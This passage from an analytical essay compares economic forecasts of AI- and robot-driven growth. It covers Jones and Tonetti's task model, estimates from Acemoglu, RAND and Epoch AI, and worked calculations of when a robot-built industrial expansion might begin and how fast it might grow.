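At an elasticity of 0.3, even unlimited manufacturing adds only 35% to total output. People who lost factory jobs could move into care, and if they doubled the amount of care in the bottom row, total output would double too. If robots did both tasks and increased each tenfold, total output would rise tenfold whatever the elasticity.

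Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. If AI could do an unlimited amount of cognitive work and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by half with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3.

Their full model adds research, which AI can also automate. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which funds more research and improves the machines again. Growth therefore speeds up, but very slowly. The January version used an elasticity of 0.5 and put output per person 4% above its previous trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. The March revision by Jones and Tonetti lowers the elasticity to 0.3 and the gain in 2060 to 13%. Growth rises from 2% a year now to only 2.5% by 2075.

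Those results assume that AI continues the automation of the past 70 years. In a second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, well above the actual rate, then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. In a later version of the paper, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest case, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

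The historical estimates behind the model are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had taken over, and got 33% for 1950 and 81% for 2023. From this they calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points.

The model also has only one final product, which people can consume, invest or spend on research, and this limitation matters more for robots. In the model, building a robot uses a little of every task in the economy, including care. Real robot factories need steel and electricity but not childcare, and Binder's tables list such industries separately. The model is therefore more useful for forecasting total income than for estimating how fast industry could copy itself.

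### Other forecasts of GDP

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates published between 2023 and 2025. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year, mostly because they assume very different amounts of automation.

The lowest estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He calculates that AI can affect 20% of tasks and that companies can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Saving 27% of the labour cost on these tasks would cut total labour costs by about 1.2%. Labour is only part of the cost of production, so productivity would rise by about 0.7% over the decade. Goldman Sachs estimated a productivity gain of 1.5 percentage points a year, but excluded outdoor and other physical jobs. Neither figure is a forecast of what capable robots would do.

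Economists who assume full automation get much higher growth rates. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated that growth would reach about 18% a year if AI could do all work within 20 years. Like Jones and Tonetti, they assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, compared a world that limits AI to tools for human workers with one that allows AI agents to work independently and copy themselves. These are boundary cases, not predictions. In simulations from 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster (median 2.6) and ended about 3.6 times as large as the economy without them. An extra 3.8 points a year would normally only double its relative size in 20 years, so some simulations with explosive growth probably raised the 3.6 figure.

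In Sytsma's model, growth was at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045 if AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce. Partial automation raised growth much less. The results depended most on how quickly computing power could be turned into agents and on the share of output invested in computing.

In Epoch AI's 2025 podcast episode *AI in 2040*, Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data, expected AI to be able to do all cognitive work by about 2035. They thought this could bring growth of 10% a year before robots made much difference. Epoch AI estimates that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do remotely, so growth much above 10% would need robots.

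The 10% figure looks high for cognitive automation alone. One of the speakers suggested that automating 1% of tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. Automating the remote tasks over a decade would add only three points to annual growth, for a total of about 5%. To reach 10%, companies would have to automate those tasks in less than four years, or faster research would have to supply the remaining growth.

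The speakers expected three years of robot building after 2035 to produce hundreds of millions of robots or more. They based this mainly on how many robots money could buy. At $100,000 each, 100 million robots would cost $10 trillion. That is almost a third of annual American GDP, and having the money doesn't guarantee that suppliers could make the parts. The speakers considered growth by 2040 too uncertain to forecast. They were also very uncertain about when full cognitive automation would arrive, and one gave a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050.

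The table arranges the main figures by how much human work machines replace.

| Forecast | Work that machines take over | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks in ten years | 0.07 points extra a year | — |
| Goldman Sachs | Part of office work | 1.5 points extra a year | — |
| Jones and Tonetti, March version | A growing share, at the historical pace | 2.5% by 2075 | 28 years |
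| Forecasting Research Institute, economists' rapid scenario | Machines able to do most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% in the late 2040s | 20 years |
| Epoch AI podcast | All cognitive work | 10% by about 2035 | 7 years |
| Korinek and Suh | All work | 18% | 4 years |
| Binder, 2017 methods at emergency utilization | All work, with full reinvestment | 80%, physical output | 14 months |

The survey specifies what robots can do but not how many there are or what they cost. Jones and Tonetti treat robots as ordinary capital. Unlike Binder, neither follows the growth of a robot industry.

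### Why these forecasts are so far below a yearly doubling

Doubt about AI progress explains only a small part of the gap. Economists' median forecast rises by just one percentage point when they assume the rapid scenario happens. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a separate panel, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely than the economists did but gave similar economic forecasts.

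The institute also found that the economists' differing views on how AI would affect growth accounted for 19.4% of the total variation in their forecasts for the late 2040s, while their differing views on AI progress accounted for 0.3%. Most of the remaining variation was each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts Cunningham, who has argued that forecasters disagree about AI far more than about economics.

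The result may understate disagreement about robots, because each scenario combines progress in software and robotics. Respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually imagined faster progress in cognitive AI and slower progress in robotics. Some of those who forecast 3.5% may therefore have been imagining excellent software but only mediocre robots.

Timing matters more in Jones and Tonetti's model, where faster improvement in machines raises growth in 2040 from little more than 2% to nearly 10%. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes almost all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots that can do general work will arrive. Bayesian Investor expects them around 2030, while Jones's slower case implies the 2040s or later. But a later arrival date can't explain the survey's 3.5%, because the rapid scenario specifies what robots can do in 2030.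 For those economists, the delay would have to come from slow adoption.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to weak links. The elasticity of substitution matters enormously as long as some essential task needs people, but it stops limiting growth once machines do every task, as the example with manufacturing and care shows. Bayesian Investor makes the same point and expects later shortages to be of things like energy, which an industrial economy can produce more of.

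Measuring growth by GDP could explain much of the remaining difference between the forecasts. In the same example, suppose manufacturing doubles every year for ten years and care doesn't change. Manufacturing rises about a thousandfold, but at an elasticity of 0.3 total output rises by only 35%, or 3% a year. An economist who forecasts 3% GDP growth and an engineer who forecasts that manufacturing will double every year could therefore be describing the same economy.

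That example is extreme. Much of the output of an industrial explosion would be new robots and factories, which GDP counts as investment, so measured growth would probably be well above 3% during construction. Even so, a slow GDP forecast doesn't by itself rule out very fast physical growth. Some of the survey's more optimistic respondents also doubted that American GDP would remain a useful measure in a radically changed world.

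Binder's calculations suggest that people who forecast slow growth are implicitly assuming less than full automation, if their forecasts refer to physical output. Low saving alone wouldn't make growth that slow. Even with a savings rate of 20%, electricity output in Binder's model grows by about 12% a year if plants run at emergency utilization and construction causes no delays. Someone who accepts those figures but expects 3.5% growth must think that industry will still depend on human workers.

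The survey answers fit that reading. In the rapid scenario, economists expected 55% of American adults still to be in the labour force in 2050, and workers to receive 45% of the economy's output, down from about 55% now. If cheap robots could do every job, wages would be a much smaller share. The economists' forecasts are consistent with the scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all.

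In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines can eventually do everything. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, considers faster growth distinctly possible if AI and advanced robots could perform every human task. But Jones argues that the large gains must wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. Computers show why partial progress can disappoint. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

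This answer is more convincing for total income than for industry. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people might keep for decades are caring for a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. An expanding industry has little use for most of these. It does need electricians, but wiring a new factory designed for robots should be easier than rewiring a renovated building.

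The historical evidence also comes from machines that did particular tasks, such as computers that could invert a matrix but not repair a pump. If robots continue to improve one task at a time, the last few jobs in mining, construction and maintenance could take decades to automate, as the economists expect. Robots that could learn almost any manual job would remove many weak links at once, which has not happened in the past 70 years.

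## Which assumptions move the start date and which move the speed

The start date of robot-driven growth depends mostly on when AI reaches human level and how long capable robots take to follow. Neither has much effect on how fast output grows afterwards. The speed depends on how many hours plants run, how much of their output goes into expansion and how quickly builders finish new plants. Operating hours and construction delays also affect the start date.

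### A worked start date

The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that AI can do every remote job by January 2030 and adds three waiting periods to that date.

The first assumption is the capability lag. A lag of half a year fits Binder's view that capable robots would follow quickly. Lee is more sceptical but gives no figure for this step, so a lag of eight years stands in for views like Lee's.

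The wait for the first robot factories comes next, and Denain and Rivière put it at about six months in China to two years in the West.

The last wait is the time from those factories to a doubling of electricity output. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives 2.4 years with no construction lag, 4.3 years with a half-year lag and half of output saved, and 6.7 years with a one-year lag and 30% saved. The two lagged figures include the wait for the first factories, because no new capacity opens until the lag has passed. Subtracting the lag leaves 2.4, 3.8 and 5.7 years.

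| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | 0.5 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| Wait for the first robot factories | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| From those factories to twice the electricity | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 5.7 years |
| **Onset if automated industry must double within a year** | January 2032 | January 2034 | January 2041 |
| **Onset if electricity output must double** | Mid-2033 | Late 2036 | Late 2045 |

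The earlier criterion allows one year after the first factories open, because an industry that starts from almost nothing should double at least once in that time.

Changing one input at a time while holding the others at their middle values shows how much each one matters. The table adds the AI milestone for comparison, using the two dates Binder mentions.

| Input | Range | Change in date, automated industry | Change in date, electricity |
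|---|---|---|---|
| AI milestone | 2030 to 2050 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Capability lag | 0.5 to 8 years | 7.5 years | 7.5 years |
| From first factories to twice the electricity | 2.4 to 5.7 years | None | 3.3 years |
| Wait for the first factories | 0.5 to 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |

The capability lag ranks above the other two waits only because its range is so wide. If its maximum is below about four years rather than eight, the time needed to expand industry matters more. Better evidence about robots' abilities would therefore narrow the range of start dates more than better estimates of factory construction times.

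The three waits together move the electricity date by more than 12 years. Binder reasonably points out that a few years of slow adoption are small next to the 20-year range for AGI, but for someone already fairly confident that AGI will arrive around 2030, the waits are the main source of uncertainty.

A forecaster could easily count two other delays twice. The first is the time needed to build factories, which companies can do while engineers are still improving the robots, as Tesla is doing in California and Texas. If the first factories were ready when capable robots arrived, the middle date for electricity would move from late 2036 to late 2035. The second is the time a small seed investment takes to grow, which covers the same expansion as the electricity model, so a forecaster should use one or the other.

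### What changes the growth rate

The next table starts from an economy that reinvests everything, runs its plants at emergency utilization and has no construction lags. Each row changes one assumption. The growth rates come from Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, except the one in the reinvestment row, which is half the starting rate.

| Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
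| None | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Plants never stop | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Plants keep their present hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Mining, oil and gas need five times the capital | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Lags of two years for buildings and six months for equipment | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Half of output goes to consumption | 0.40 | 21 months |
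| Mining, oil and gas need ten times the capital | 0.32 | 26 months |

Multiplying the capital needs of mining, oil and gas by 20 would lengthen the doubling time to about four years. But most of that slowdown comes from oil and gas, and an economy would have switched to nuclear or solar power well before they needed that much capital. Among the more plausible changes, consumption has the largest effect, and it is harder to avoid than oil and gas.

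The effects also combine. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy doubles in 2.1 years if plants keep their present hours, 1.5 years at emergency utilization and one year if they never stop. By Binder's own figures, the tenfold cost increase cuts the growth rate by about 40% at present working hours, from 0.56 to 0.33, although he writes in his August article that it wouldn't affect the rate significantly. The economy would still grow extraordinarily fast, but output after ten years would be about a tenth of what it would have been without the increase.

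The doubling time of output rises almost linearly with the cost of robots and computing. With free labour and present working hours, output doubles in a little under 14 months. Robots and computing add just over one month at their expected cost and about 12 months at ten times that cost. If the pattern continued, a hundredfold increase would raise the doubling time to roughly 11 years. A moderate error in the price of robots therefore has little effect on the doubling time, but a very large error in the amount of computing that AI needs could have a large one.

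Construction delays also reduce how much better machines speed up growth. According to Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, once these delays are longer than the doubling time, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of capital's productivity.

### Why robot prices matter more at the start

An employer buying one of the first robots compares it with a person. If the robot costs more than the work is worth, the employer keeps the person and the robot industry stays small. In a fully automated economy, employers no longer make that comparison. Expensive robots take a somewhat larger share of investment, but most capital is still in buildings and other machinery.

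Todd's figures can be used to locate the threshold. A humanoid costs about $100,000 and lasts three years. Maintenance costs a third of that price each year, electricity costs about 3 cents an hour, and the AI might initially cost as much as $10 an hour. Suppose the robot works around the clock at half the speed of a $30-an-hour worker, so that it does $15 worth of work an hour.

| Case | Robot price | AI cost per hour | Payback time |
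|---|---|---|---|
| Starting costs, half of human speed | $100,000 | $10 | Nearly 10 years |
| AI costs fall by two-thirds | $100,000 | $3.33 | 17 months |
| Robot production doubles four times | $41,000 | $10 | 16 months |
| Both | $41,000 | $3.33 | 6 months |
| Starting costs, full human speed | $100,000 | $10 | 8 months |

In the first row, the robot wears out long before it pays for itself. A firm that wants its money back within two years would buy the robot in every other row. Todd expects AI algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year, so one year of progress could be enough to make the robot worth buying.

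How fast the robot works has an even larger effect. A robot that works as fast as a person is worth buying at the starting price, and even a $300,000 robot doing $30 worth of work an hour would pay for itself in about 14 months before running costs. Human-level AI could therefore create a large market before robots became cheap. Without it, sales would depend much more on price. Anthropic's finding that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks suggests that they are not yet worth buying for most uses.

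The fall in price from $100,000 to $41,000 follows a learning curve. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by a fraction *b*, the cost after *n* doublings is

**starting cost × (1 − *b*)^*n***

Todd uses 20% for *b*, but his range across industries is 5% to 40%. This choice greatly affects how many robots manufacturers must make before the price reaches $41,000.

| Cost reduction per doubling | Doublings needed | Yearly production, starting from 10,000 |
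|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 | 34,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 160,000 |
| 5% | 17 | 1.7 billion |

At 5%, manufacturers would need to make nearly 20 times as many robots a year as the world now makes cars, so learning alone would reach that price very slowly. At 20%, they would need to make about three times the number expected in 2026. Somebody has to buy those robots before they pay for themselves in ordinary work. Researchers, theme parks and governments buy them now, which helps the industry lower its costs, but there may not be enough such buyers to support several more doublings.

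Learning curves describe average costs over many years, but a shortage of parts could push prices up during a boom. Limited ability is also an obstacle, since simpler humanoids such as Unitree's are already cheap but can do little useful work.

### When robots can do 19 tasks in 20

Robots would probably take over some tasks years before others. If people still did one task in 20, production would run short of workers once it had grown 20-fold, but Binder expects AI to take over the remaining tasks before then.

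The 20-fold figure assumes that robots take over 95% of the work in factories. If 100 people run a group of factories, five of them can then do the remaining tasks. If the other 95 learn to do those tasks too, the same workforce can run 20 times as many factories.

If none of the 95 can move, the five remaining people are already fully occupied and production can't grow at all. In general, if people must do a share *h* of the work and a fraction *m* of the freed workers move to it, production can grow by a factor of

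**(*h* + *m*(1 − *h*)) / *h***

| Share of freed workers who move | Limit with one task in 20 left | Limit with one task in five left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 1 times |
| One in seven | 3.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Half | 10.5 times | 3 times |
| All | 20 times | 5 times |

The best evidence on how easily people move between occupations concerns office workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides American jobs into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all others. From 2010 to 2019, about one in seven unemployed people who found a job moved from one group to the other. Among those who had previously worked in cognitive occupations, 19% switched groups. The share was 10% for managers and professionals and 28% for sales and office workers.

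These people had no special reason to change occupation, so more than one in seven could move in an industrial boom. In the study's most extreme scenario, where the pressure to move is greater, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in other occupations are 34% higher than they would have been without AI, yet 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

By 2030 in this scenario, cognitive occupations have lost jobs equal to about 13% of the labour force, but total unemployment has risen by about 8 percentage points, so other occupations have absorbed somewhat more than a third of the people displaced. If the same share kept finding other work, the limit with one task in 20 left would be about eightfold. The result depends heavily on the assumption that changing occupation becomes much harder than in normal times. Most of the disruption also comes after 2027, which leaves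 little time for retraining.

Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, so their model still has physical jobs for office workers to take. In an industrial explosion, robots would fill many of those jobs. On the other hand, a machine operator would have less to learn than a lawyer to become a mechanic, and the model doesn't count moves from one physical job to another as changes between the two groups.

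Binder's 20-fold figure is therefore an upper limit for a fixed workforce, but production could nearly quadruple even if only one freed worker in seven moved into the work still left to people. In Binder's model, electricity takes about four to six years to grow that much without construction lags. A shortage of human workers would be more likely to slow the second or third doubling than to prevent the first, unless robots left much more than a twentieth of the work to people.

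*GATE* gives a less strict limit because it lets additional work on automated tasks make up for some of what is missing elsewhere. If machines can do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, the effective labour supply can grow by a factor of

***M* × *h*^(1/*ρ*)**

where *M* is the increase in the number of people doing each remaining task, and *ρ* is a negative number that measures how well one task can replace another. At the model's default value of −0.65, with one task in 20 left, the labour supply could grow 100-fold even if nobody moved. At −2.33, which corresponds to Jones and Tonetti's lower estimate of how replaceable tasks are, it could grow only 3.6-fold.

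The 100-fold limit seems much too high for a factory. More assembly work can't make up for a broken pump that nobody can repair, so a factory is closer to the case in which every task needs a fixed amount of work. A 100-fold limit is more plausible for a whole economy, where companies can change what they make.

In Potlogea and Ho's model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do 50% to 70%. When they assumed that workers can't change tasks, that investors are uncertain and that investors expect lower returns from research, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. The model leaves out robots, so these figures are only weak evidence about factories, but they suggest that growth could speed up well before the last tasks are automated.

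### How much dexterous hands would cost

Better hands would let robots leave fewer tasks for people, but they need many more parts. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation has fairly simple hands, whereas Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the devices that produce movement, in each hand. If much of the industry chose designs like Tesla's, the number of reducers per robot could at least triple.

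The simpler humanoid uses 6 planetary, 4 cycloidal and about 12 strain wave reducers, or about 22 in total. Tripling the total would add about 44, most of them small reducers for the fingers. If all of these were strain wave reducers, each robot would need about 56 of them. The world makes about 12 million strain wave reducers a year, enough for roughly 210,000 such robots, so the supply of reducers for fingers would limit production more than the supply for hips and elbows.

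Making 10 million of these robots a year would take about 47 times the present supply of strain wave reducers, while the simpler robot would need a 20-fold increase in planetary and cycloidal reducers. If suppliers could expand 30-fold in three years, the top of Denain and Rivière's range, growing 47-fold instead of 20-fold would take about nine months longer. The delay could be longer in practice, because finger reducers are much smaller than those in other joints and existing factories may not be able to make them.

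Most robots might not need such hands. Denain and Rivière point out that logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. If only one humanoid in five had complex hands, the average robot would need about 21 strain wave reducers. Present supply would then be enough for about 580,000 robots a year, more than the existing limit of 500,000 set by the other reducers. Manufacturers could therefore build some highly dexterous robots for repair and maintenance without slowing total production.

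### Inputs that change together

The low, middle and high cases in the worked example treat the three waits as separate, but better AI could shorten all of them. An AI that quickly learned to control robots would probably also be good at designing factories, finding suppliers and keeping plants running at night. If AI needed years of practice to handle unfamiliar machines, robots would arrive late and the first factories would also have more trouble reaching full output.

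Suppose each wait has a 25% chance of its low value, a 50% chance of its middle value and a 25% chance of its high value. These probabilities are invented. The table compares the results if the three waits are independent with the results if all three are always low, middle or high together.

| With the AI milestone fixed at January 2030 | Independent waits | Waits that move together |
|---|---|---|
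| Chance that electricity doubles before 2035 | 13% | 25% |
| Chance that it doubles in 2043 or later | 9% | 25% |
| Chance that all three waits are low | 1.6% | 25% |
| Average date | Early 2038 | Early 2038 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 years | 4.6 years |

The average date doesn't change, but very early and very late dates become much more likely, so a forecaster who treats the waits as independent will be too confident. Real waits would fall between the two columns, because however good the AI is, concrete needs time to set and new machine tools have to be built.

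The start date and the speed are also likely to move together. AI that brings robots sooner could also run factories for more hours and build new ones faster, which would shorten the first doubling and every later one. This may be part of the reason forecasts fall into distinct groups. The sooner a forecaster expects AI to solve practical problems, the shorter the lags and the faster the growth they will tend to choose.

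A later AI milestone can shorten the wait between the milestone and industrial growth, because industry has longer to prepare. In the middle case, suppose AGI came in 2040 instead of 2030, the capability lag had fallen from two years to one, and the first factories were already open. Electricity output would then double in late 2044, which is eight years later than in the original case, compared with a ten-year delay in AGI.
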